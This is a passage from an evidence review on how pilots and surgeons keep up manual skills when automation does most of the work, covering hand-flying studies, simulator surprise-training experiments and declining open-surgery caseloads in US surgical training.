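Even where the manual permits hand-flying, many pilots avoid it because they fear the consequences of flying imperfectly. Airlines routinely analyse recordings from their aircraft to spot hazards before they cause an accident, a practice known as flight-data monitoring. They flag flights that go outside set limits, for example by approaching the runway too fast. People are generally less precise than an autopilot, so a pilot who practises flying by hand is more likely to have a flight flagged.

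One respondent told IATA that "FDM [flight-data monitoring] is used to punish pilots." Another described an airline that treats any flagged event punitively if the pilot could have used the autopilot instead. The manuals there appear to encourage hand-flying, but the safety culture discourages it. Respondents to Advani's survey also described a strong fear of showing up in the data. These are individual comments, and neither survey measured how many pilots stay on autopilot for this reason. But the incentive not to practise is clear enough, because practising carries a personal risk now and its benefit comes in an emergency that may never happen.

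The same incentive affects formal tests. A pilot who conducts evaluations for the FAA told the inspector general's auditors that most candidates "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can", to reduce the chance of an error while being graded. A test that lets people choose their level of automation may therefore show very little about how well they would perform without it.

EASA's advice could make the fear worse. The agency asks airlines to monitor how hand-flying affects deviations from average flight precision. When autopilots fly nearly all of the time, that average mostly reflects the autopilot's precision, so even competent hand-flying will tend to look like a deviation.

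IATA recommends that airlines monitor hand-flying without punishing pilots for any deviations recorded. RASG-PA goes further and suggests that airlines accept more variation from crews who are practising, until their skills improve. It also tells pilots not to let fear of the data stop them from practising. That advice is unlikely to achieve much by itself, because the fear is reasonable at an airline that does punish deviations. The extra tolerance seems more promising, but airlines would have to apply it narrowly, because limits loose enough to excuse every practice flight would also miss some unsafe approaches.

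## Do pilots who fly by hand more often fly better?

Pilots who have recently made more landings hold an aircraft closer to its intended path, at least in a simulator. This supports the regulators' advice as far as controlling the aircraft goes. There is much less evidence that hand-flying helps with the mental skills needed to fly without automation, such as navigating without a computer or working out which instrument has failed. Researchers have also mostly compared pilots who differed in other ways, which makes it hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from practice.

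### Steering and navigating without automation

Casner and colleagues tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, in a NASA simulator. Eleven said they at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off and the flight director on, but only two ever practised on raw data. None practised navigating without the flight management computer, which stores the route and tracks the aircraft's progress along it.

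To test hand control, the researchers asked the pilots to follow a route already programmed into that computer. The pilots flew the arrival three times, once with full automation, once by hand with the flight director and autothrottle on, and once by hand on raw data. They flew the approach and the missed approach (breaking off a landing and climbing away) only in the two hand-flown conditions. Straying more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude counted as an error.

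During the arrival, pilots missed 4 of 48 speed assignments with full automation, 11 with the flight director and 7 on raw data, but the differences were not statistically significant. They made few errors on the approach. In the missed approach, however, they missed 12 of 32 speed assignments in one hand-flown condition and 2 of 32 in the other. The paper's text and table seem inconsistent about which condition was worse. If pilots did worse on raw data, that would suggest that practising with the flight director on is not enough.

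Casner and colleagues concluded that the pilots' hand control was largely intact, if a little rusty. That seems a fair description of how safely they flew. But the study can't rule out a moderate decline in skill, because it included only 16 pilots and nobody had tested them earlier in their careers.

The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate using radio beacons instead of the flight computer. All but one still knew how to tune a beacon and fly to it, but they had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. Four pilots failed to start a descent to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart. Three went below the minimum altitude for the approach, and six flew the wrong heading after breaking off the landing. Only one of the 16 completed the whole exercise without a navigation error.

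### Recognising a failed instrument

The researchers also made three instruments fail, after secretly disabling the system that would normally have warned the pilots. The numbers below are out of 16:

| Failure | Said something was wrong | Cross-checked other instruments | Diagnosed the problem | Went off altitude or heading, or reached a stall warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 |
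| Heading indicator wrong | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| All airspeed readings wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

The airspeed failure resembles the one on the Air France flight. Fourteen pilots correctly lowered the nose at the first stall warning, but only five added power. Half of them went on to trigger at least four warnings, and one triggered 13. Nearly all of these pilots noticed the problem and eventually diagnosed it, so their weakness was in responding quickly and correctly.

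These failures are the part of the experiment most relevant to checking a machine's work, because the pilots had to decide which cockpit readings to believe. In the altimeter test, a correct reading was available elsewhere in the cockpit, and all five pilots who did not look for it strayed from their altitude.

Practice with puzzling instrument readings did not seem to help. The seven pilots who said their airline's recurrent training at least sometimes covered such readings did no better than the other nine on any of the three failures. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may rehearse only a few familiar failures, which would not teach pilots to handle abnormal events in general. With so few pilots, though, the study could have missed a modest benefit.

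Attention was a better predictor of performance. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the immediate task, some other aspect of the flight or something unrelated. They were thinking about unrelated things 20% of the time when the flight computer was navigating and 5% when it was not. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56) and triggered more stall warnings when the airspeed readings failed (0.76).

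Casner and colleagues think that pilots who stop following what the automation is doing may lose the ability to do it themselves. If so, paying attention to the automation is a form of practice. But the correlation could also arise because some pilots are less attentive than others, both in tests and on ordinary flights. The estimate is also imprecise because the study had only 16 pilots. The data are compatible with a true correlation for navigation errors anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8.

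### Recent landings and career experience

The best evidence that recent practice matters comes from comparing short-haul pilots, who land often, with long-haul pilots, who rarely do. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, tested 126 pilots from one European airline. The airline's rostering department picked them at random, which avoids the risk that only confident pilots volunteer. They fell into four groups:

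| Group | Average age | Total flight hours | Years since flight school | Landings in past 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 30 | 3,438 | 6 | 16.1 |
| Short-haul captains | 43 | 11,276 | 18 | 16.6 |
| Long-haul first officers | 36 | 7,204 | 12 | 2.4 |
| Long-haul captains | 50 | 14,969 | 24 | 3.5 |

The pilots flew a simulated approach to Munich in gusty wind and rain. The autopilot and flight director failed eight minutes before landing, so they had to follow the airport's radio guidance beams on raw data. The short-haul pilots stayed closer to the beams. Recent flight practice predicted performance significantly better than total flight hours, hours on that type of aircraft or time since flight school did.

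*Stirring the Pot* (Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar, 2018), a second analysis of the same flights, reports the size of the difference. Pilots measure how far they are from the beam in dots, marks on the cockpit display. Between 1,000 and 270 feet, the long-haul pilots' typical sideways error was about 0.24 to 0.28 dots, roughly twice the short-haul pilots' 0.12 to 0.15. The long-haul pilots also moved the control stick more, often correcting in two directions at once, which flight instructors advise against on these aircraft.

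Those averages are well within the licensing limit of one dot, but some pilots exceeded it. Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues report in *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* that 7 of 27 long-haul captains exceeded the limit at some point, compared with 2 of 30 short-haul first officers. The two groups closely resemble the corresponding groups among the 126 pilots and probably include some of the same people, so this study does not independently confirm the result.

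Age is unlikely to explain the gap between the fleets. The short-haul captains were older than the long-haul first officers and had left flight school earlier, and the researchers found that age and rank had only minor effects. Some of the gap may instead come from the aircraft. The short-haul pilots flew an Airbus A320 and the long-haul pilots an A340, which is much heavier and lands about 17 knots faster. Airbus designed the two to handle alike, and the licensing limits are the same for both, but the researchers accept that pilots cannot fly them identically.

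Landings are also a rough measure of hand-flying. The three large airlines' flight recordings showed slightly less than five minutes of it per flight. At five minutes per flight, the short-haul pilots would have flown by hand for about 80 minutes in the previous month and the long-haul pilots for between 12 and 18. That would make a little over an hour a month enough to fly noticeably better. But pilots who land more often also get more practice at judging a descent, slowing the aircraft and setting the flaps, which may explain some of the benefit.

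Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, avoided differences between aircraft by testing 66 Boeing 737 pilots from a single British low-cost airline. They flew an approach on one engine in a crosswind, without the autopilot, flight director or autothrottle, and then had to break off the landing because of low cloud. An examiner rated 22% of them tolerable but weak. All had just passed their annual licence check in the same simulator, which probably made the group look better and more alike than usual.

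The pilots had flown from zero to ten approaches by hand in the previous month, an average of three. Those who had flown more approaches by hand held their speed more steadily. The correlation was 0.44 after allowing for total flight hours, so recent hand-flying accounted for about a fifth of the variation. Total flight hours had no significant link with any measure of performance.

Ebbatson concluded that recent hand-flying matters more than hand-flying earlier in a career, but the thesis supports this less firmly than it first appears to. Of its 74 measures of performance, about four would be expected to correlate with any given kind of experience by chance. Twelve were linked to recent hand-flown approaches and six to career hours in less automated aircraft. But Ebbatson seems to have used a more lenient statistical test for recent practice, since a correlation of 0.38 has a p-value (a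 measure of how easily chance could produce a result) of 0.005 in that analysis and 0.010 in the career analysis. By the stricter test, only five of the twelve links to recent practice remain significant, while all six links to career hours do. The steadier speed is one of the five. It is the best argument for recent practice, because career experience was linked only to how pilots moved the controls, not to how accurately the aircraft flew.

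The pilots in this study also had some choice about how often they flew by hand. Pilots who are good at it may be more confident and switch off the autopilot more often, so the skill may be causing the practice. Haslbeck and Hoermann's comparison is less affected by this problem because a long-haul pilot cannot choose to make 16 landings a month.

### A study that found no difference

Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, had 30 US airline pilots fly five basic manoeuvres using raw data, without a briefing. A check pilot graded each manoeuvre from 1 to 5, where 4 was the standard for an airline pilot's certificate. The average grade was below 4 on all five. Pilots did best on take-offs, at 3.2, and worst on holding (flying a racetrack pattern while waiting to land), at less than 2.4. Airline pilots usually see raw data during take-off but almost never fly a holding pattern with it, so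 their grades roughly matched how often they practise each manoeuvre that way.

The pilots had been more confident than this. All of them agreed at least somewhat that they could fly a take-off with an engine failure, an approach and a missed approach on raw data alone. Four in five strongly agreed that they usually flew by hand below 10,000 feet. Gillen did not ask how often they did so on raw data, which the test required.

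Gillen also compared 18 pilots of narrowbody airliners with 12 pilots of widebodies. In 20 hours of assigned flying, a narrowbody pilot might make 12 to 15 take-offs and landings, while a widebody pilot typically makes two. Yet the two groups' grades did not differ significantly, which seems to contradict the results from Europe.

I put more weight on the European result. Haslbeck and Hoermann tested four times as many pilots and measured their errors continuously, while Gillen's five-point grades can easily hide a small difference. Gillen also points out that the widebody pilots had more experience of older aircraft with less automation, which may have made up for their lack of recent practice. That explanation fits poorly with the claim that recent practice outweighs career experience, so it does not fully resolve the conflict. Gillen found low skill but had no earlier grades for the same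 pilots, so the study cannot show that their skill had declined.

### What pilots forget when they stop flying altogether

*Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024), a study for the FAA, compared eight current pilots with eight who had not flown airliners at all for 6 to 12 months and eight who had not done so for 12 to 24 months. Each pilot flew a simulated trip from Phoenix to Los Angeles, divided into seven scenarios.

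Pilots seemed most likely to forget how the automation works, including what the flight computer does and how it interacts with the autopilot and autothrottle. They also seemed to get somewhat worse at collecting and combining information and making estimates, and those who had been away longest did these things slightly less often. Planning, prediction and communication held up better, as did local knowledge such as the terrain around Phoenix.

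Half of the 24 pilots had trouble programming and checking a holding pattern in the flight computer, and the current pilots were no better at it than the others, so time away did not explain every difficulty. Each group had only four pilots per type of aircraft, so the comparisons can suggest which skills are fragile but cannot give a reliable rate of loss.

Lubold and colleagues recommend continual practice, along with training in self-assessment, because pilots were sometimes wrong about what they had done. No group in the study received extra practice, so the recommendation to practise is an inference. The results also suggest that a pilot returning after a year may most need to relearn the automation itself, which flying on raw data would not teach.

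### Has hand-flying reduced accidents?

None of these studies randomly assigned pilots to fly by hand more or less often on ordinary flights. An airline could ask some of its pilots, chosen at random, to fly several raw-data approaches a month when conditions are suitable. It could then compare their first attempts at an unannounced simulator test with those of its other pilots. Anderson and colleagues ran a similar trial with nurses and CPR. Without such a trial of pilots, regulators lack the evidence they need to set a quota for hand flying.

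These studies also don't link an airline's hand-flying policy to its accident rate. Leonidov (2025), in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, comes closest. The paper analyzes 73 accidents and incidents between 2010 and 2024 in which crews lost control of a commercial jet in flight. Reports on 41 of them cited poor manual flying, late recognition of what the aircraft was doing or wrong control inputs. Leonidov acknowledges that the effect of fading skills on accident rates is difficult to isolate, and relies on indirect signs like these.

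The 41 cases provide little evidence about how many accidents more hand-flying would prevent. Late recognition is often a failure of attention or understanding, and hand-flying may not fix it. The count also doesn't compare crews who practised often with those who did not.

Such a comparison would be hard because these events are so rare. Leonidov's figures work out to about one per six million flight hours. An airline flying a million hours a year would have one every six years or so, and researchers would need decades of records from many airlines to detect even a large effect. They would also need to know how much the pilots flew by hand, but most of the US airlines that the inspector general audited did not analyse this.

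Leonidov also proposes a training schedule, using an exponential curve like the one for calculating a practice interval. He assumes that cognitive flying skills decline by about 30% in four months without practice and attributes this figure to Casner and colleagues, who did not report any such decline. They tested each pilot once, and the pilots had not stopped flying. The four-month gap comes from Mengelkoch's older study, and the only similar percentage in the Casner paper is the roughly 30% of variation in navigation errors that mind-wandering accounted for. The schedule may still be sensible, but it should not be treated as a measured result.

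### What hand-flying maintains and what it misses

Hand-flying probably helps pilots control an aircraft smoothly and accurately, especially its speed on approach. The European studies have different weaknesses but point to this same conclusion, and it would be surprising if practising a physical skill didn't improve it. The benefit may be modest, since the pilots in Casner's study controlled the aircraft fairly well with little raw-data practice. But emergencies leave less room for error than routine flights, so even a small improvement could matter.

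Casner and colleagues think that hand-flying with the flight director on is probably not enough to keep the skill of reading the instruments sharp, and they recommend at least some additional practice on raw data. This is a reasonable judgement, but only two of their pilots practised that way, so they could not test it properly.

Hand-flying does much less to maintain navigation skills. Even on raw data, a pilot can follow a route that the computer has planned and drawn on a map, as all 16 pilots did in the hand-control test. Most of them sometimes flew by hand at work, but almost all made mistakes when they had to navigate without the computer. To maintain their navigation skills, pilots would have to practise navigating without the computer, or at least work out where the aircraft is and what comes next before looking at the screen.

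Diagnosing a failed instrument is even less like ordinary hand-flying, because the instruments are right on almost every flight. A pilot can fly hundreds of raw-data approaches without having to doubt the readings. Practicing this diagnosis requires instruments that give false readings, and for safety it has to be done in a simulator.

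## Do simulator drills carry over to real emergencies?

Simulator drills prepare pilots well for emergencies that look like the drill, but less well when the same emergency comes without warning or in an unfamiliar form. Varying the drills and telling trainees less beforehand seems to help, at least with problems related to the ones they practised. But researchers have mostly measured whether practice in one simulator session improves performance in a later one, so there is very little evidence from real flights.

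In many drills, the trainee knows what will happen, when, and how to respond. The stall recoveries that US airline pilots must repeat every two years can work this way. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose. If the instructor announces the stall, the pilot practises only the recovery. In a real emergency, the pilot first has to notice that something is wrong and work out what it is, often while busy with something else. The Air France copilots never mentioned their stall warning, so they may not have reached the point where a well-rehearsed recovery would have helped.

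### The same emergency, expected and unexpected

In 2013, Casner, Geven and Williams tested how 18 working Boeing 747 pilots responded to emergencies in familiar and unfamiliar forms (summarised by the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society in *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?*, 2015). All 18 responded correctly when the emergencies came in the form they knew from training, but they frequently struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies came in forms they had not practised. Geven, an airline pilot, argued that ordinary drills don't give pilots practice at recognising an emergency in the many forms it can take.

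These emergencies were both unexpected and unfamiliar, so the experiment could not separate the effects of surprise and unfamiliarity. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, isolated surprise by giving 20 airline pilots the same stall twice. The pilots first practised recovering from eight stalls and other upsets, with feedback from an instructor. In one test, the researchers told the pilots that a stall would come when they passed a landmark. In the other, the researchers told them the next part of the experiment was about spatial disorientation, a false sense of the aircraft's position or motion. Just before the landmark, the researchers asked the pilots to read a sickness scale near the throttle, and triggered the stall while the pilots were looking away.

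The researchers scored four parts of the recovery: switching off the automatic throttle early, lowering the nose first, taking enough load off the wings, and adjusting the trim to help keep the nose down. Pilots got an average of 1.35 fewer of these right in the surprise stall than when they expected it. Of the 20 pilots, 14 got fewer right, six got the same number, and none got more. All of them still recovered without a dramatic loss of altitude.

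Landman and colleagues distinguish surprise, a mismatch between what people expect and what happens, from startle, the body's reaction to something sudden or threatening. The pilots felt more startled by the unexpected stall but not significantly more anxious, so their mistakes probably came more from having to rethink the situation than from fear. One pilot described having a different "mental image" of the task and needing to switch. Some of the difference between the tests may also come from the pilots looking away, which they did in only one test, although several thought this distraction was realistic.

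A larger experiment suggests that pilots who know a procedure may still fail to use it. In *An Evaluation of Several Stall Models for Commercial Transport Training*, Schroeder, Bürki-Cohen and colleagues (2014) briefed 45 airline pilots on how to recover from a stall, then asked them to fly an approach to an airport in Washington, telling them it was for familiarisation. At about 2,000 feet, a 74-knot tailwind built up within five seconds and stalled the aircraft. Only 10 pilots followed the procedure correctly, and only 19 kept lowering the nose until the stall warning stopped. One pilot repeated "get the nose down" aloud without doing it and afterwards could not explain why.

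The same pilots later did well on announced stalls, averaging scores in the top band of the grading scale. This contrast overstates the effect of surprise, because they had practised in the simulator by then. The tailwind was also extreme, and the marking was strict. But an airline that saw only the announced stalls would not have known how its pilots might react to an unexpected one.

### Practising without knowing what will fail

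If drills leave out recognition, instructors can restore it by telling trainees less. Van Oorschot worked with Landman at Delft University of Technology to compare this kind of practice with scripted drills (*Using Unpredictability and Variety in Pilot Training to Improve Performance in Surprise*, 2017). The results published in 2018 cover 20 airline pilots, ten in each group.

The simulator had a jet's cockpit but handled like a light twin-propeller aircraft, which was largely unfamiliar to the pilots. If one engine of such an aircraft fails, the other pushes it off course and makes it roll. Below about 80 knots, the controls are too weak to counter a working engine at high power, so adding power makes the problem worse.

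Both groups spent about half an hour flying 14 short practice runs with an engine or rudder failure. Pilots in the scripted group heard in advance what would fail and how to respond, and repeated each kind of failure several times in a row. Pilots in the varied group heard only that something would go wrong. The instructor explained the failure after they had tried to deal with it, let them try once more with different details, and then moved on to another kind of failure. The researchers also changed the wind, the timing and which engine failed.

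All the pilots then took a surprise test at a different airport. One engine gradually lost power, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. The pilots had practised handling each failure, but not landing with both.

| Result of the surprise test | Varied practice | Scripted practice |
|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Landed somewhere else | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Lost control in the air | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
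| Average throttle on the working engine at 80 knots | 19% | 56% |

This is a very large difference for half an hour of practice. The groups were not perfectly random, because the researchers balanced them by moving three pilots with relevant experience into the scripted group, which should have improved that group's results. Three pilots in the varied group had briefly lost control of the aircraft's roll during practice, so they had already seen the main danger. The difference in landings remained statistically significant without them.

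Varied practice probably works because it forces trainees to diagnose the problem. A pilot who hasn't been told that the left engine will fail has to check the instruments, feel how the aircraft is handling and rule out other causes before responding. Changing the details also helps pilots see which ones matter. Someone who always practises the same failure in the same wind may learn a fixed set of movements, whereas varied practice is more likely to teach the principle that uneven power turns the aircraft and that the turn is hardest to control at low speed.

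Practice was harder for the varied group, who generally took longer to identify what had failed. An instructor watching both groups might well have thought the scripted group was learning more. Spaced CPR training likewise looked less effective at first than it turned out to be. The pilots didn't seem to mind the extra difficulty, as both groups rated their practice near the top of the scale for interest and enjoyment.

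The varied group's practice differed in several ways at once, including how much they knew beforehand, how much the details changed and the order of the failures, so the experiment can't show which of these helped. The surprise test also came straight after practice, so the experiment didn't measure how long the benefit lasts.

The benefit did not clearly extend to an unrelated surprise. In a separate test, the speed display gradually fell further below the aircraft's true speed. The varied group took 118 seconds on average to identify the fault and the scripted group took 136, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only nine usable results per group, the data are compatible with anything from a reduction of about 50 seconds to an increase of about 15 with varied practice, so a moderate benefit remains possible.

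This experiment supports Bainbridge's case for teaching general strategies for handling new combinations of familiar faults, but it provides little evidence of a general skill at handling surprises. Drills therefore need to cover the main kinds of failure people might face, and this presumably applies to drills for researchers too.

### When drills teach the wrong thing

Bad drills can leave people worse prepared for real emergencies. Instructors used to teach pilots to escape an approaching stall by applying full power and losing as little altitude as possible. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Rebuilding Stall Defenses* (2010), pilots often practised this recovery as a scripted precision manoeuvre to prepare for a test. Holding altitude made the exercise easy to grade, but it required keeping the nose up, which can prolong a real stall.

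In Schroeder's experiment, 11 of the 45 pilots responded to the surprise stall warning by holding the nose where it was and applying full power, as the old method taught. The researchers counted this as handling engine power incorrectly. They concluded that airlines still had to undo years of training in the wrong procedure, even though most of the pilots said their own airline no longer emphasised altitude.

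Simulators can also mislead pilots if they behave differently from real aircraft. In a 2011 Flight Safety Foundation article, Advani complained that pilots had used recovery techniques that work in a simulator but would be ineffective in the air.

*Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity on pilot trainees* recounts the fatal 2009 crash of Colgan Air Flight 3407 in Clarence Center, New York. The crew reacted to an unexpected stall by pulling back on the controls and overriding an automatic safety system. Training that rewards pilots for holding altitude could encourage this mistake, but a single crash cannot show that it did.

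Some training experts also worry that stall practice might make pilots slower to react to warnings in a real emergency. To practise recovering from a full stall, pilots often have to fly into one, ignoring several warnings on the way. Because of this concern, Schroeder and colleagues turned off the stick shaker, which vibrates the controls to warn of a stall, while their airline pilots were entering practice stalls.

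In *Negative transfer of training* (2022), Landman, Mol and colleagues tested the idea with 40 airline pilots at TNO, a Dutch research organisation. Half the pilots flew into each practice stall themselves, continuing past the alarms. The other half began each exercise with the simulator paused at the point where they had to act, so they always responded immediately. Each group practised for about 30 minutes and then faced an unexpected stall.

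The pilots who had practised flying past the alarms were no slower to react. In *Does deliberately going beyond alarms in stall recovery exercises lead to negative training?*, a journal version of the same experiment, Landman, Mol and colleagues report that these pilots lowered the nose after 2.36 seconds on average, compared with 2.49 for the others. But they felt more time pressure, rating it 66 out of 100, compared with 53 for the others. The researchers suggest that practising at their own pace had left these pilots less ready for a stall that developed suddenly.

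Flying into the stalls may also have taught pilots to recognise them better. In a test with six situations, some of them false alarms, the typical pilot who had flown into the stalls got all six right, compared with five for the typical pilot who had always started from a paused stall. The difference was not quite statistically significant. Four pilots in the paused-stall group mistook the shaking caused by flying too fast for a stall, and nobody in the other group did.

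This is only partly reassuring. The experiment had roughly a one in four chance of missing a medium-sized effect on reaction time, and half an hour of practice is unlikely to change habits that experienced pilots have built over years. The researchers recommend that pilots both fly into stalls to learn the signs and suddenly take over a stalled aircraft to practise making sense of it quickly.

Recent practice may also prompt the wrong diagnosis. In another of the tests, pilots received an unexpected warning that the aircraft was about to hit the ground. One pilot did nothing at first and later explained, "my speed and pitch seemed okay", which suggests the pilot was still checking for a stall. One pilot from each group flew into the terrain in this test.

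### Training pilots to pause

Another approach is to train pilots to manage their own reaction to any emergency. NLR's *Startle Effect Management* (2018), a study for EASA by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre, describes a technique the centre developed with the airline KLM. Pilots first lean back, take a deep breath and check on their colleague. They then call out what they observe, without interpreting it, before deciding what to do.

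Forty-four KLM pilots volunteered for a 90-minute class and about an hour of coaching in a simulator. In a test before the training, 8 of the 19 pilots with usable results called out their observations before interpreting them, and at the end 16 did. NLR reports this as the only statistically significant improvement among the six behaviors it measured. That judgment seems too strict for the breathing exercise, which nobody used at first and 11 of the 15 pilots with usable observations used at the end. But this shows only that the pilots followed their instructions. The number who stayed calm fell from 17 to 15.

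Calling out observations first could stop a crew from jumping to conclusions, so the main result is encouraging, but the study had no comparison group that spent the same time practising without the technique. The test emergency also changed, from blank cockpit screens before training to a lightning strike that froze the autopilot controls afterwards. Some of the improvement may therefore come from ordinary practice or an easier final test.

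Pilots also used the technique less as the session went on. Among those with usable observations, 24 took a deep breath in the first simulator test after the class, but only 18 did in the last one. NLR recommends repeating the training regularly and starting it when pilots first learn to fly.

*A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle* suggests that varied, unexpected scenarios could reduce the fear that makes startle worse. This is plausible, but in the varied-practice experiment the two groups showed no statistically significant difference in how startled they felt.

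### What happens on real flights

The KLM study is unusual because it surveyed pilots again after they returned to work. Straight after the training, 39 of the 44 pilots said they would or probably would use the technique. About two months later, 18 answered a follow-up questionnaire, and nine of them had experienced a startling or surprising event since the training. Only one of the nine had used the technique to control their emotions during it, and the others could not say why they hadn't. Seven of the 18 had used it in other circumstances and found it calming.

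The sample is tiny, and the pilots who answered may have been the most enthusiastic. Their cockpit colleagues often hadn't done the training, which would have made the technique harder to use. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat success in a simulator, or a pilot's stated intentions, as proof that the training will carry over.

Other evidence from real flights is more positive but also weak. In *Findings from interviews with pilots on spatial disorientation*, 11 of 13 participants said that training helps them recognise disorientation in flight. The interviews cannot show how well they would have recognised it without the training. Pilots who failed to recognise their disorientation may also not know that it happened, or may not have survived to be interviewed.

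*Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events* (Hancock, Cruit and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the wider research for the FAA and found that a formal meta-analysis was not possible. Real stalls are too rare to use for comparing types of training, but the KLM answers suggest that smaller surprises are common. An airline could randomly assign some pilots to varied drills and compare how crews handled these smaller events over the following year.

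## How do surgeons keep up open surgery when most operations use small incisions or robots?

US trainees in general surgery must log a minimum number of operations before they graduate, but few of these have to be open. Surgeons also practise open techniques on cadavers, animals and models, and some teams rehearse the switch from a robot to open surgery. This practice improves performance in tests, but there is very little evidence that it helps patients.

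It is also unclear how much harm the loss of open experience has done so far. *Complex Thoracic Resections in the Minimally Invasive Era*, a review of chest surgery by Argento, Rendina and Maurizi (2026), describes the loss of open skill as a foreseeable risk but says nobody has yet demonstrated a decline.

### Why surgeons still have to open patients up

In open surgery, the surgeon makes a cut large enough to see and reach the organ. In laparoscopic surgery, the surgeon uses long instruments through several small cuts and watches a camera image on a screen. Robotic surgery also uses small cuts, but mechanical arms hold the instruments and the surgeon steers them from a console. The robot makes no decisions, so it is less automated than its name suggests, but using it gives surgeons less practice at open surgery, just as using an autopilot gives pilots less practice at flying by hand.

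Patients usually recover faster from small cuts, so surgeons prefer to start that way, but sometimes they have to convert to open surgery. They have time to plan the incision if the reason is scar tissue or unusual anatomy, but if a large blood vessel is bleeding, they have to open the patient and control it immediately. Argento and colleagues write that the most feared cause of such a conversion in lung surgery is an injury to the pulmonary artery, and that the outcome depends largely on how quickly and well the surgeon responds.

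Surgeons convert about 1% of robotic operations to open surgery, according to *Emergency undocking in robotic surgery* (Ryan, Shakir and Francis, 2026), but the rate varies by operation. In one group of hospitals that Argento and colleagues cite, surgeons removing a lobe of the lung converted 3.6% of robotic operations and 12.9% of those done with a camera and hand-held instruments.

Patients whose surgeons convert to open surgery often do worse. *An artificial intelligence-designed predictive calculator of conversion* reports that 2.8% of colon cancer patients died within 30 days after a conversion, compared with 1.4% without one. Surgeons convert when the case is difficult, so this difference doesn't show that they are bad at open surgery. A fairer comparison is between converted patients and those who had open surgery from the start. For rectal cancer, *Minimally invasive converted to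 open versus upfront open surgeries for rectal cancer* found no significant difference between these two groups in deaths or complications.

Argento and colleagues caution that similar findings in chest surgery come almost entirely from hospitals whose surgeons have plenty of experience with open surgery, so the results cannot show how a surgeon without that experience would cope.

### How much open surgery trainees still do

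Gallbladder removal shows the change most clearly. Sirinek, Willis and Schwesinger (2016), in *Who will be able to perform open biliary surgery in 2025?*, counted open gallbladder removals at two teaching hospitals. Between 1981 and 1990, before laparoscopy, trainees had done an average of 70.4 by graduation. The average fell to 22.4 in the following decade and to 3.6 between 2004 and 2013. Including affiliated hospitals raised the last figure to 10.2.

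National figures are similar. St John, Caturegli and colleagues (2020), in *The Rise of Minimally Invasive Surgery*, used the case logs that US general surgery trainees submit to the ACGME, the body that accredits their training programs. The table gives the average number of operations per trainee:

| Operation | Open, 2003/04 | Open, 2018/19 | Laparoscopic, 2003/04 | Laparoscopic, 2018/19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
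| Gallbladder removal | 13 | 8 | 91 | 122 |
| Appendix removal | 29 | 5 | 18 | 66 |
| Colon removal (part or all) | 48 | 35 | 4 | 26 |
| Groin hernia repair | 48 | 46 | 12 | 40 |

Trainees were therefore doing more of these operations in total. Open appendix removal, once a routine first operation, had nearly disappeared, while open hernia repair had barely changed. According to *Failing to prepare*, the average graduate did 143 gallbladder removals of all kinds by 2022/23, up from 123.9 a decade earlier.

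Researchers disagree about whether the same thing is happening to surgery on the aorta, the body's largest artery. Surgeons now repair most aortic aneurysms (dangerous bulges in the artery wall) from inside, by threading a lined tube through a blood vessel. Open repairs of abdominal aneurysms fell by 76% between 2003 and 2013, according to Medicare data cited in Cleveland Clinic's *Analysis Shows Dramatic Declines in Open Vascular Surgery Training in U.S.*

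*Training In Complex Open Aortic Surgery Is Fading* (Hamouda, Kang and colleagues, 2026) found that vascular surgery fellows graduating in 2024 had done an average of 5.7 complex open aortic operations, down from 11.0 in 2001. But *The New Golden Age Of Aortic Training* (Lauve, DiLosa and colleagues, 2026), also based on the logs, found that recent fellows averaged 48.6 open aortic cases, compared with 47.7 for those who trained between 2007 and 2010.

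Both can be right because they counted different operations. Lauve and colleagues included work on blocked arteries and operations to clear a path to the spine, which had become more common. They also found that recent trainees did fewer open aneurysm repairs than the earlier fellows. *The current status of aortic training among vascular surgery trainees* (Cui, West-Livingston and colleagues, 2025) found an average of about 18 open aneurysm repairs per graduate between 2013 and 2023, and almost no decline in open aortic surgery as a whole.

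Vascular trainees still perform many open abdominal operations, but they see fewer of the hardest cases. This is a concern because the patients who still need open aortic surgery increasingly have infections, failed implants or anatomy that rules out repair from inside the artery.

### Minimum case numbers

The ACGME requires general surgery trainees to complete at least 850 major operations, including 100 basic and 75 complex laparoscopic ones. In 2020 there was no overall minimum for open surgery, and St John and colleagues called for one. Trainees must also complete 85 operations on the gallbladder and bile ducts, but none of these has to be open.

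One exception is open thoracotomy, an incision into the chest, which has a national minimum of five. Trinity Health Michigan's *2025 Defined Category Averages* (2025) shows that the program's graduates averaged 234 basic laparoscopic operations, more than twice the requirement, but only six open thoracotomies.

The rules for vascular surgeons are more specific. ACGME's *Defined Category Minimum Numbers* (2022) requires trainees graduating from 2024 onwards to have done at least 30 open abdominal operations, including 15 on the aorta. The average trainee in Cui's study had done about twice the required number of aortic operations, so the rule probably makes a difference only at programs with few open cases.

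The FAA advises airlines not to set this kind of quota without validated evidence, and the surgical numbers don't seem much better supported. St John and colleagues say it is unclear how many operations are enough, or how closely the number relates to competence. They also warn that the logs contain errors and do not show how much of each operation the trainee performed. Still, a quota prevents a program from graduating surgeons who have done almost no open aortic work, which advice alone would not do.

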